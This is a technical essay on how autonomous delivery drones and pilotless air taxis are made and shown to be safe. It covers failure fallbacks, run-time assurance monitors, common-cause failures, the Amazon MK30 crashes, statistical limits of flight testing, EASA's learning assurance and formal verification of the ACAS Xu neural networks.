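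**Lost link.** Buildings block radio signals, so short gaps in the control link are common. A parcel drone that turned back after every two-second gap would complete few deliveries. If it waits a minute before reacting, it flies another 1.5 km while nobody can intervene. After that wait, flying home is a reasonable choice for the drone, since home is at most 6 km or four minutes away. For the air taxi, it is usually better to continue to the planned pad, where it is expected, than to turn round on a route where other aircraft are following. Crewed aircraft that lose their radios also generally keep to their known route, so that controllers can predict where they will go.

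**Loss of satellite navigation.** The aircraft can easily detect jamming, which drowns out the satellite signal. Spoofing is harder to detect because it replaces the signal with a false one that may look normal. Inertial sensors can track position without an outside signal, but their errors grow quickly. A constant error b in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. With an error of 0.05 m/s², plausible for a cheap sensor, the drone's estimated position is off by about 2.5 m after 10 seconds and 90 m after a minute. To stay within a few tens of metres of its path, the drone therefore needs another source of position within about half a minute.

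To prepare for this failure, Wisk plans to practise landings and missed approaches without GPS at a test pad it opened in California in October 2026. The pad has transceivers for precise navigation in poor visibility. AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) reports that a helicopter with a pilot aboard will make the first landings, and that Wisk had not said whether any aircraft had used the pad. The transceivers help an aircraft land at the pad but not navigate across a city to reach it.

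**Loss of a motor or battery.** Suppose the air taxi hovers on six rotors. If one stops, the flight computer also has to shut down the opposite one to keep the aircraft level. The other four must then each produce 1.5 times as much thrust. The power a rotor needs is roughly proportional to thrust^1.5, so total power rises to (4 × 1.5^1.5) ÷ 6, or about 1.22, times its original level. The three-minute hover reserve then lasts less than two and a half minutes.

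Amazon tests for this failure by using software to stop a motor, its speed controller or a propeller on a flying MK30, which must then return and land on a reserved pad. In service, an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025, damaged its propellers and still landed safely. A year later, another hit a fibre-optic cable near Detroit after making a delivery. A resident told a local television station that it lost a propeller and struggled to climb (Gil, 2026, *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*). It ended up on a neighbour's garage, tangled in power lines, and nobody was hurt. A collision may damage more than the one propeller that a test switches off, and it happens near the ground with other obstacles close by.

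Under EASA's "continued safe flight and landing" requirement, an air taxi must be able to fly on to a suitable landing site after such a failure. The crew may use emergency procedures, but the landing must not demand exceptional piloting skill. In a pilotless aircraft, the software must be able to fly those procedures itself. A battery fire is the hardest case, because flying on to a pad and landing immediately are both dangerous. The designer has to show that the battery casing can contain the fire for longer than it takes to reach a pad from anywhere on the route.

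**Closed landing site.** If the air taxi is notified of the closure before it slows to a hover, it can use its whole reserve, enough for ten minutes or 33 km of cruise, to reach another pad. Each minute of hovering uses as much energy as 11 km of cruise, so after two minutes it can only reach pads within 11 km. The fallback should therefore divert the aircraft early, even though the closed pad may reopen a minute later.

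### Containment, flight termination and parachutes

Containment is meant to keep a faulty drone inside its planned area, and SORA divides the airspace into zones for this purpose. The planned flight stays within the flight geography, which is surrounded by a contingency volume where the drone can correct a deviation. The ground risk buffer is a strip of ground beyond both, where the drone may fall if the correction fails. According to EASA, containment must meet one of three levels of robustness, depending partly on how many people live in the neighbouring area and whether a crowd has gathered outdoors within 1 km.

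The last resort is flight termination, which ends the flight immediately, usually by cutting the motors. A parcel drone that loses power at a height of 80 m and a speed of 25 m/s falls for about four seconds and lands up to 100 m further on. If the system takes two seconds to react, the safety buffer on the ground needs another 50 m.

A parachute softens the impact but makes the landing place harder to predict. If it takes 30 m of height to open, the drone travels up to 60 m forward in that time. The drone then descends from 50 m at perhaps 5 m/s, and a 10 m/s wind carries it another 100 m. The operator may need a buffer of 160 m instead of 100 m, and in a suburb the wider buffer could include a school.

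Flight termination suits a drone flying beside open fields, but over a dense city there may be no empty ground inside the buffer. It is not an option for an air taxi carrying passengers. Some light aeroplanes carry a parachute for the whole aircraft, and an air taxi could too, but the parachute would not have time to open during the lowest part of each takeoff and landing.

### Run-time assurance

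All these responses depend on software that detects problems and selects an action. Some of it may be too complex to check fully, such as a neural network used to find a clear landing spot. Run-time assurance is a way to use such software without relying on it for safety. A simpler, trusted monitor checks the software in flight and switches to a simple backup if the software behaves incorrectly. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work on "using simplicity to control complexity".

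The main standard for this architecture is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). It defines the architecture's parts, and the table shows how they apply to the parcel drone.

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job, without having passed the usual aviation checks | A neural network that steers towards a clear landing spot |
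| Input manager | Checks incoming data for consistency | Compares height from satellites with height from air pressure |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour by the complex function or the whole aircraft | Checks that the drone is inside its permitted area |
| Switch | Passes on commands from one source only | Cuts off the neural network |
| Recovery function (the backup) | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Hand-written code that climbs to 80 m and flies home |

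The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. Suppose a drone flies at 25 m/s towards a motorway it must not cross, the system takes one second to sense, decide and switch, and the drone brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 25 m before it starts to brake and 25² ÷ (2 × 4) = 78 m while braking. The monitor must trigger at least 103 m before the motorway. With a 10 m/s tailwind, the distance grows to 188 m. The standard allows for this by letting the trigger threshold change in flight.

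If the backup returns control as soon as the drone is back inside the limit, a faulty complex function may steer it straight out again, and the two could alternate every few seconds. The standard's first edition (2017) treated repeated triggers of the backup on one flight as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who include drafters of the 2021 edition, explain that the monitor, switch and backup must meet the level of assurance normally required for the complex function's job, which is the strictest level if the job is safety-critical. The complex function itself does not have to meet that level, so a developer can buy it off the shelf, even from the car industry, and update it later with little recertification. The backup may perform worse, for example by flying home without delivering the parcel, but it must work everywhere the complex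 function operates.

The standard calls this last condition coverage, and it is hard to meet. The parcel drone's parachute, for example, does not cover the delivery hover, so the developer has to find another backup for the hover or stop the drone from hovering so low.

A monitor also has to recognise the hazard. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of Collins Aerospace slides, says that a learned component may still contain surprises, but that the architecture ensures they have no impact on safety. This is plausible for limits on height, speed or position, which simple code can check, but much less plausible for a camera system that overlooks a cable. To catch that error, the monitor would need its own way of finding cables, which might make it almost as complex as the system it checks.

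Monitors can conflict, as the Oregon test suggests. A traffic monitor may call for a descent while a terrain monitor calls for a climb. The standard requires a clear order of priority but lets the designer choose it. NASA research that led to the standard combined monitors for terrain, boundaries and forced landings, and considered when protecting human life should come before saving the aircraft. Putting human life first resolves many conflicts for a parcel drone, but often doesn't help with the air taxi because there are people both on board and below.

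Nagarajan and colleagues describe three examples, two of which keep a person as the final backup. In one, a pilot can take over from a learning autopilot, and in the other, a safety pilot stands by during test flights. The third, a German study of low-flying cargo aircraft, has no human backup. Instead, software ends the flight if the aircraft crosses a boundary, so that it cannot reach a populated area. A pilotless air taxi over a city can use neither kind of backup. Its developer can adopt the architecture but still has to invent a suitable backup, which is the hardest part.

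### How much a safeguard helps

Suppose a complex function fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the safeguard misses one failure in 1,000. A miss includes every way the safeguard can let a failure through, whether the monitor overlooks it, the switch sticks or the backup does not work. If the two are independent,

1 in 10,000 × 1 in 1,000 = 1 unsafe failure in 10 million hours.

Now suppose that a tenth of the function's failures have a cause that also defeats the safeguard, such as a shared sensor or power supply. The rate becomes

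1 in 10,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) = about 1 in 100,000 hours,

which is a hundred times worse. The share of failures with a common cause, which reliability engineers call the beta factor, quickly dominates the result:

| Share of failures that defeat both | One unsafe failure per |
|---|---|
| None | 10 million hours |
| 0.1% | 5 million hours |
| 1% | 910,000 hours |
| 10% | 99,000 hours |

With a 10% share, even a perfect safeguard against all the other failures would leave the rate at one in 100,000 hours. The developer would gain more by giving the monitor its own sensors, power supply and software. The fleet of 20 air taxis flies 21,900 hours a year, so it would have an unsafe failure every four or five years with the 10% share and every 457 years with none. Even with none, the rate would be a hundred times what EASA allows for a catastrophic failure condition. The 10% share is an illustration,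 and a developer cannot easily measure the real share because people often fail to anticipate common causes.

### False alarms

A monitor can also trigger when nothing is wrong. Suppose this happens once in 1,000 hours, and the function it monitors fails once in 10,000 hours. Ten out of eleven alarms would then be false. The fleet of parcel drones would make about 36 unnecessary landings a year, which would annoy some householders and create regular work for a recovery team.

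The fleet of air taxis would make about 22 needless emergency landings a year and two necessary ones. If one emergency landing in 100 kills someone, the rates of fatal accidents, still assuming independence, are:

- 1 in 10 million hours from failures the safeguard misses;
- 1 in 1 million hours from emergency landings after real failures;
- 1 in 100,000 hours from emergency landings after false alarms.

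The safeguard is still worth having. Without it, if every failure of the function were fatal, there would be a fatal accident every 10,000 hours, about nine times as often as with the safeguard. But false alarms account for 90% of the accidents that remain. ASTM's 2017 edition advised manufacturers to minimise false triggers because they undermine users' confidence and disrupt operations. They are also a direct danger when the aircraft is carrying passengers over a city.

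Designers can make the monitor wait for several bad readings in a row, but the aircraft loses height during the delay. A drone that loses power at 15 m hits the ground in under two seconds. A graded response works better for the air taxi, which could fly to the next pad on its route after a doubtful reading and land at once only after a confirmed failure.

### The MK30 crashes of December 2024

On 16 December 2024, an MK30 drone at Amazon's test range in Oregon dropped a package at a dummy house and flew back to its pad. At 217 feet (66 m), it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 m). These details are from *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal.

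RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of an NTSB record of that day's crashes, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". According to DroneDJ (2025), the NTSB also told the New York Post that the drones had falsely detected a touchdown. Cutting the motors after touchdown is a sensible safety measure because it protects anyone who walks up to the drone, but in this case it was activated falsely.

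The faulty altitude reading after a software update is well established, but it is unclear whether rain contributed. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made the lidar, a laser sensor that measures height, more easily confused by rain. However, FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

Bloomberg also reported that the previous model, the MK27, had two squat switches, metal prongs on its underside that were pushed in when it touched the ground. The MK27 registered a landing only if two of its three sensors detected one. Amazon left this backup off the MK30. Three unnamed people told Bloomberg that the switches had been removed, and one of them described the two-of-three rule. The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention the switches. Amazon called the report misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate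 their function.

If the old vote had still been in place and both switches had worked, they would have outvoted the lidar and probably prevented these two crashes. That does not establish that the MK27 was safer overall. Amazon later said it was using several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading could not cause an accident, which suggests that the drone needed an independent check, though not necessarily a switch.

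Voting helps only if the sensors fail independently. If three sensors are each wrong one time in 1,000, independently of one another, at least two are wrong at once about three times in a million. If all three readings pass through the same faulty software, voting adds no protection against that fault. The standard's input manager can also check whether a reading is consistent with how the aircraft can move. A drone that was at an altitude of 66 m one second ago cannot now be on the ground unless it fell at an average of 66 m/s. This check would catch a sudden jump in the reading, but not a slow drift.

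### Faults that affect a whole fleet

Two drones crashed within four minutes of each other because both had the same software. A pilot's mistake usually affects one aircraft, but a faulty update affects every aircraft that receives it. Gil reports that Amazon's drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day. If an update caused one crash in 1,000 flights, installing it on the whole fleet would cause six crashes a day. Installing it on 5% of the fleet first would cause about one every three days, and a ten-day trial would have about a 95% chance of revealing the fault.

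The two drones that struck the crane in Arizona, also MK30s, hit it in quick succession. The first collision happened at about 09:49, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a site that republishes investigation records, and FLYING reports that the second came while the crane operator was still looking into the first. The American pilots' association AOPA saw this as a sign of a "systemic problem". A fleet-level fallback could have helped by keeping other drones away from any spot where one unexpectedly stopped reporting, until someone found out why. A failed radio would sometimes close a route, but that is a minor disruption for a parcel service.

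SORA covers such events only briefly. EASA recommends examining shared failures when several drones fly relative to one another, as in a light show, and expects operators with many flights to keep their own drones apart. SORA leaves the risk of collisions between drones to a later version.

For air taxis, landing sites are the scarce resource. Suppose a city has 200 air taxis, each making 15 flights of 12 minutes spread over a 15-hour day. On average, 40 are in the air. A storm then closes all but four pads, each of which can take one aircraft every three minutes. Each air taxi takes off with enough energy for a 12-minute flight and a 10-minute reserve, so even one that has just taken off can stay up for only 22 minutes. In that time the four pads can take 28 aircraft. At least 12 have nowhere to land, even with perfect coordination and no mechanical faults, and supervisors would have to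 deal with all of them at once.

In a network outage, by contrast, all air taxis can continue as planned if each one reserved a landing slot before takeoff and stored it on board. But an aircraft that has lost its link cannot receive a warning that a storm has closed its pad. Continuing, otherwise the safest response, could therefore be wrong when bad weather caused the outage. Weather sensors on the aircraft or a separate radio beacon on each pad would help distinguish this case from a simple outage.

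The operator can prevent the worst of this by limiting departures. Four pads can each take three aircraft within a 10-minute reserve, so an operator that wanted a guaranteed place for every air taxi, including those near the end of their flights, could have only 12 in the air unless it built more emergency pads. The number of pads would then limit the fleet more than aircraft reliability would. In October 2026 the FAA published draft design standards for the sites where such aircraft land, but according to AIN, guidance for sites serving aircraft with no pilot on board will have to wait for further research.

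## Showing that automated and learned functions are reliable enough

A safeguard's value depends on how often the function behind it fails, and a claimed failure rate, such as once in 10,000 hours, needs evidence. To provide it, a developer can fly the aircraft and count failures, follow a disciplined development process, or prove mathematically that the software never does certain things.

| Evidence | Parcel drone | Air taxi |
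|---|---|---|
| Hours flown | Can establish the permitted rate of losses of control within months or a few years | Exposes common faults, but cannot establish one failure in a billion hours |
| Development process | Finds code that departs from its requirements | Carries most of the argument for hand-written code, but does not measure a failure rate |
| Mathematical proof | Works for simple functions, such as a check that the drone is inside its area | Works for some collision-avoidance logic, but not yet for a camera that has to recognise a clear landing pad |

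### The 3/r rule

Suppose an aircraft fails at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that it flies T hours without a failure is e^(−rT). If a test ends with no failures, the developer can rule out any rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ r, or about 3 ÷ r

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours without a failure. Showing that it is below one per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, which the world's jet airliners fly in about 40 years.

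| Aircraft and limit | Highest permitted rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for a fleet of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel drone, with credit for roofs and a parachute | 1 in 3,250 hours | 9,750 | 3 months |
| Parcel drone at assurance level IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 10 months |
| Parcel drone, with credit for roofs only | 1 in 32,500 hours | 97,500 | 2.7 years |
| Air taxi, SORA ground target | 1 in 32.5 million hours | 97.5 million | 4,500 years |
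| Air taxi, one catastrophic failure condition | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 137,000 years |

Even a drone ten times more reliable than the limit has a 26% chance of at least one failure during the test. One failure raises the total test time needed from 3/r hours to about 4.7/r.

The rule also assumes that the test resembles real service. In 9,750 hours of ten-minute delivery flights, a drone makes 58,500 deliveries, far more than it would make while circling a field for the same time. If most failures happen while the drone hovers over a garden, the developer should count deliveries instead of hours and use the same formula, with r as the failure rate per delivery.

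### Certifying a drone by flying it

The FAA's durability and reliability method uses flight tests in place of much of the component-by-component analysis that airliners need. The manufacturer flies the drone across the range of weights, winds, temperatures and heights in which it will operate. No failure during these tests may lead to a loss of control, a departure from the planned area or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. Once a drone has begun the tests, all its flights count, so the manufacturer cannot exclude any that go badly. In separate tests, the manufacturer deliberately causes likely failures, such as a lost link. The Matternet M2, a four-rotor delivery drone, received a type certificate through this process in September 2022.

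The method works for drones because their permitted failure rate is high enough to measure, whereas an airliner's is far too low. Test drones are also cheap, and a crash at an empty range hurts nobody.

Flight testing has another advantage for drones with learned functions. It tests the aircraft as a whole, so testers can count crashes without having to explain how a neural network reaches its decisions. But the result covers only the conditions in the test. A drone that has never flown near a trampoline might mistake one for a clear landing spot, however many hours it has flown.

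### What a software update does to earlier evidence

Strictly, failure-free hours count only for the software version in use when they were flown. If an operator of 20 parcel drones updates the software every month, the fleet flies about 3,000 hours on each version. By the 3/r rule, a month without failures shows only that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 hours.

Discarding all earlier test evidence after a software update is too pessimistic, because the update leaves parts such as motor bearings unchanged. Engineers can trace which functions a change affects and repeat only the relevant tests. However, a change may affect more functions than they expect. Before Amazon's two MK30 crashes in Oregon, for example, an update that changed altitude readings also changed when the motors cut out.

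A small chance of a serious mistake in an update can outweigh a long record of safe flights. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that an update is harmless, but if they are wrong, it will crash the drone on one flight in 100. The expected crash rate from the update alone is then 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000 flights. If the drone is allowed one loss of control in 3,250 hours, or one in 19,500 ten-minute flights, that is about twice the allowed rate.

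Retraining a neural network is harder to check than an edit to code, because it can change every weight in the network and therefore any of its outputs. Developers can replay recorded sensor data through the new version and compare the results. This works well for a function that only recognises objects, but less well for one that steers, because a different decision would have taken the drone somewhere the recording does not show.

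### Service records

Operators advertise large totals, but the totals support weaker conclusions than they seem to.

EHang's nearly 100,000 flights are the largest record for a passenger-carrying pilotless eVTOL. If none was fatal, the rule puts the fatal accident rate below one in 33,000 flights. At that limit, the example fleet of 20 air taxis, making 300 flights a day, would have a fatal crash every 16 weeks. In flight hours, the limit is at best one fatal accident in 14,000, while American helicopters have about one in 143,000. EHang's record is therefore consistent with an aircraft much safer than a helicopter or one ten times more dangerous.

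The company counts "safe flights", which would leave out any unsafe ones. The more than 3,000 accident-free flights by its two certified operators are a better-defined record, but they only support an upper limit of one accident in 1,000 flights.

Zipline reported its millionth drone delivery in April 2024, after more than 70 million miles of flight. At about 100 km/h, that is 1.1 million flight hours. If nobody on the ground died, the death rate is below about 2.7 per million hours. Supporting SORA's target of one per million would take roughly 190 million miles without such a death. Much of the early flying was over thinly populated country, in a fixed-wing aircraft that drops its parcels by parachute, so this record is weaker evidence about the hovering drone that Zipline uses for deliveries to American homes.

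Wing had made hundreds of thousands of deliveries by 2025. Half a million ten-minute flights would add up to 83,000 hours. If no aircraft lost control in that time, the record would be enough to show that losses of control happen less than once every 28,000 hours. Showing fewer than one death per million hours would take 18 million such flights without a death. Losses of control are far more common than deaths, so a full record of them would be more useful to a regulator, but the advertised delivery totals don't include them.

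Operators also have some freedom in deciding what counts as a failure. In September 2022, a Wing drone came down on power lines in a suburb near Brisbane and cut off electricity to about 2,000 homes. Wing described this as a precautionary landing, but a safety case that assumed the drone would land on clear ground should count it as a failure.

In the United States, the NTSB's definition of a drone accident covers deaths, serious injuries and substantial damage to a drone with an airworthiness approval. If a drone drifts into a hedge and hurts nobody, the failure may appear only in the operator's own files. When only a fraction p of failures is recorded, an operator needs 3/(p × r) hours without a recorded failure, rather than 3/r, to support the claim that the failure rate is below r per hour. That is twice as many hours if half the failures go unrecorded, and ten times as many if nine in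 ten do.

### Flights with an idle safety pilot

Joby says the safety pilot touched nothing during its automated Cessna's eastbound crossing of the United States. A 4,000 km crossing at 300 km/h takes about 13 hours. Automation that needed a pilot to intervene once every 20 hours on average, a rate no passenger would accept, would still have a 52% chance of completing such a crossing without help.

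The flight shows that the automation can handle a long journey through real weather and traffic, which no simulation can fully establish. It is better evidence than a short demonstration over the company's own airfield. But the company's statement covers only the eastbound crossing. The 3/r rule does not apply if an operator reports only its best flight, because the rule assumes that someone decided which flights to count before seeing the results.

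Flights with an idle pilot also differ from flights with no pilot. The pilot can refuse to take off in poor weather, and the company can plan a more ambitious route because somebody is there to take over. A flight without an equipment failure does not test how the automation handles one.

Nobody was aboard Elroy Air's Chaparral flights or the 12-minute flight in November 2023 of a Cessna Caravan that Reliable Robotics had automated, so nobody in the cockpit could have secretly helped. The flights also show that the operator and the FAA were willing to accept the consequences of a crash at that location. They are weak evidence of reliability, because even a fairly unreliable aircraft would probably complete a few short flights without crashing.

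Safety pilots are most useful when they intervene, because each intervention is a failure that the developer can study without an accident. The rate of interventions can be high enough to measure in a few hundred hours. The developer should write down beforehand when the pilot must take over, and afterwards simulate what the aircraft would have done without the intervention, since some interventions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

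### Why machine learning breaks traceability

No realistic amount of flying can establish the air taxi's failure rate, so its safety case has to rely heavily on how engineers developed the aircraft. This approach has a good record. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178, the family of standards that includes DO-178C. The 737 MAX crashes are consistent with that claim only because MCAS met its requirements, and the requirements were wrong.

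DO-178C's chain from requirement to code depends on breaking each requirement into parts simple enough to code. Suppose the parcel drone must find a clear patch of ground 3 m across. One part of that requirement is "there is no cable here", which nobody can break down further when the input is a grid of pixels. Instead, developers train a network on thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. None of the weights corresponds to the cable requirement.

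The usual tests, which run every statement and try each condition, are also much less informative for a neural network. Its code is mostly a few loops of multiplication and addition, so processing a single picture may run nearly all of it. Full code coverage is therefore almost no evidence that the network recognises cables.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an EASA-backed study that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". "Statistical" here refers to the argument that a network will answer correctly for pictures that nobody has tested. The network itself normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time once training has ended.

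### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's approach to learned functions is learning assurance, which is evidence that developers trained, tested and implemented a function well enough for its safety role. EASA set out this approach in a concept paper on machine learning and published the second issue in March 2024. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) explains that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it, so the evidence includes both.

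The developer first declares the operational design domain, the conditions in which the function is meant to work. For the drone's landing network, this might be daylight, heights from 15 to 80 m, no snow, rain below a stated rate and gardens in one region. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of EASA's proposed third issue, the agency treats this domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers check whether an answer came from conditions that the developer declared and tested, rather than tracing it to a line of code.

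The data then has to cover that domain, so pictures taken only at noon are not enough for a drone that also flies at dusk. The developer must check the labels, record where the pictures came from and keep the test pictures separate from the training pictures. One video should not be split between the two sets, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and the network would be tested on scenes it was trained on.

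Covering every combination of conditions is much harder. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions the system is designed to operate in, has no safety gaps. It suggests dividing the domain into small cells and checking each. Splitting ten conditions, such as height, light and wind, into ten bands each gives 10 billion cells. Many combinations are impossible or unimportant, but the developer has to justify leaving them out.

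Generalisation means performing well on new examples from the same domain. Under the 3/r rule, the developer needs 30,000 independent pictures of cables, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than one cable in 10,000. A thousand frames of one cable do not count as a thousand independent pictures.

Robustness means that small changes in the input, such as a raindrop on the lens, do not cause large changes in the output. A network can generalise well on clean pictures without being robust.

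EASA arranges the work in a W-shaped process. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. A learned function needs two Vs:

1. Write the requirements and declare the operational design domain.
2. Collect, label and check the data.
3. Train the model.
4. Test the trained model on data it has not seen.
5. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
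6. Test the converted model on that computer.
7. Check the complete function against the original requirements.

The first V ends at step 4. The second is necessary because conversion can change the model. For example, if engineers round its weights to save memory, the converted network may miss a cable that the original only just detected.

This process makes errors easier to find, but it does not yet specify exactly how developers can satisfy each objective. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators give no guidelines on which tools and methods to use. EASA has funded a research project, MLEAP, on how to measure generalisation, data completeness and robustness.

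### Limits on criticality and learning in service

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07), which would put part of this approach into the regulatory framework. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and prevents safety-related systems from learning while in service (*Navigating the Runway*).

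According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone website 120mAGL, the specifications cover AI that assists people or works with them, and exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic. On that reading, a developer could not use them for a learned function that flies the air taxi by itself or that alone chooses its emergency landing site. Run-time assurance might reduce the function's criticality, if the developer could find a backup that works over a city.

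The ban on learning in service keeps updates from splitting the evidence across many versions of a network. If each of the 20 drones kept adjusting its own network, there would soon be 20 versions, each with a few hours of evidence. Under the proposal, developers would train a new version on the ground and install it through a documented change process. The disadvantage is that a fixed network cannot adapt when its surroundings change, for example when a new kind of garden canopy becomes popular, so EASA expects operators to monitor performance and detect such changes.

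The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses and that people should remain the only decision-makers. Pilots have an interest in keeping that role, but their objection to unexplained decisions also matters to accident investigators, who have to find out why a network made a wrong decision.

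Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in February 2026. A planned second proposal would connect these general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Meanwhile, the first approvals are likely to be for modest functions. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, lists runway-overrun warnings first, followed by traffic detection.

### Net safety benefit

In June 2026, EASA released the proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the person may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). A credit for "net safety benefit" may prove to be its most contested idea. According to the essay on the opening chapters, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or lower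 the assurance level below a set minimum, and an EASA board would judge each case.

Suppose a fleet of piloted helicopters has ten collisions in 10 million hours. A camera system that warns of aircraft without transmitters would prevent six of them but cause one through false warnings, reducing the total to five. Conventional certification focuses on the collision the system causes and gives no credit for the six it prevents. If the strict assurance level makes the system too expensive to install, the fleet will still have ten collisions over the same number of hours.

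The argument is strong when the system assists an existing pilot. It is weaker for a pilotless aircraft, because the benefit depends on what the system is compared with. A learned landing function seems beneficial compared with a drone that falls wherever its battery runs out, but perhaps not compared with one that always flies to a prepared site. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the benefit depends on how often the system fails, and a lower assurance level gives the regulator less evidence about the failure rate. A cautious board would want the benefit to remain even if the system failed several times more often than its developer estimated.

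The limit on catastrophic failures would prevent the air taxi's most important functions from receiving this credit. The proposal also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to gather data. For example, a landing network could choose sites during piloted flights without controlling the aircraft, and engineers could compare its choices with the pilots'. This would provide thousands of realistic examples at little risk, but it would not show what happens after a wrong choice, because the pilot would not follow the network's choices.

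### The FAA and the joint industry standard

The FAA has published less detailed guidance than EASA. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates systems that finish learning before certification from those that continue to learn in service. In it, the FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses and working within existing aviation rules where possible.

Both agencies are involved in a standard that could give developers a common method. The European standards body EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE calls it ARP6983. It uses the W-shaped process and builds on DO-178C. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on computer hardware for neural networks, predicts that regulators will accept the standard as a way to comply with their rules.

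The standard is behind schedule. In August 2025, the joint committee writing it, SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 (2025), was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

### Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks

For some learned functions, developers can go beyond testing and prove that a property holds for every possible input. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance family for larger unmanned aircraft. Its table of manoeuvres exceeded 2 GB, too much for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce an early version of the table in under 3 MB.

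*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Each network had 300 nodes in six layers. It took in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scored five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Each node passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so 300 nodes give up to 2^300 combinations of cases, far too many to check one by one. The program postponed choosing between the two cases at each node and ruled out large groups of combinations at once.

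The results were mixed:

- For two properties, all 42 networks tested never advised "clear of conflict" in the specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead.
- A limit on the "clear of conflict" score for a distant, slower aircraft held for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four. The 41 proofs took 110 hours of computing altogether.
- A related property failed for 35 of the 36 networks with a result, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable.
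- Of six properties checked on one network each, four held, one check ran out of time, and one revealed a real disagreement with the original table.

Verification programs have become much faster since then. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) allowed about two minutes for each of 186 checks on these networks, though some of those checks had originally taken days. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

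A more serious gap was that the properties covered only single outputs, whereas a collision depends on a series of outputs and on how both aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft that flies straight, all of which make avoiding a collision easier. Within about a minute, their program found encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision. In one, the unmanned aircraft was already moving clear when the network turned it back into the other aircraft's path.

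Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters when both aircraft were at the same height. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, most batches contained none. A good average over millions of simulations therefore cannot rule out danger in a small part of the operational design domain. The networks imitated an early prototype, so the result does not show that current ACAS X systems are unsafe.

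Bak and Tran proved that a version that rounded its inputs was safe, provided the unmanned aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That is faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof would not cover an air taxi. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer proved that networks for climbing and descending were safe indefinitely in some scenarios. In others, they mapped all the unsafe regions, where a developer could have a backup system take over.

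*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach. The researchers compare a network's answer with the original table at every point on a grid and, wherever the network is wrong, store the right answer in a small correction table. On board, the computer checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. Their best networks matched at least 97% of the original table, and using a network with a correction table shrank a simplified system for horizontal manoeuvres almost a thousandfold.

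The combined system is then correct at every grid point. Aircraft also fly between the points, where this check gives no guarantee, although an earlier version of the method did cover continuous regions. "Correct" also means only that the system's answer agrees with the table, so if the table gives bad advice in some encounter, the new system will give the same bad advice.

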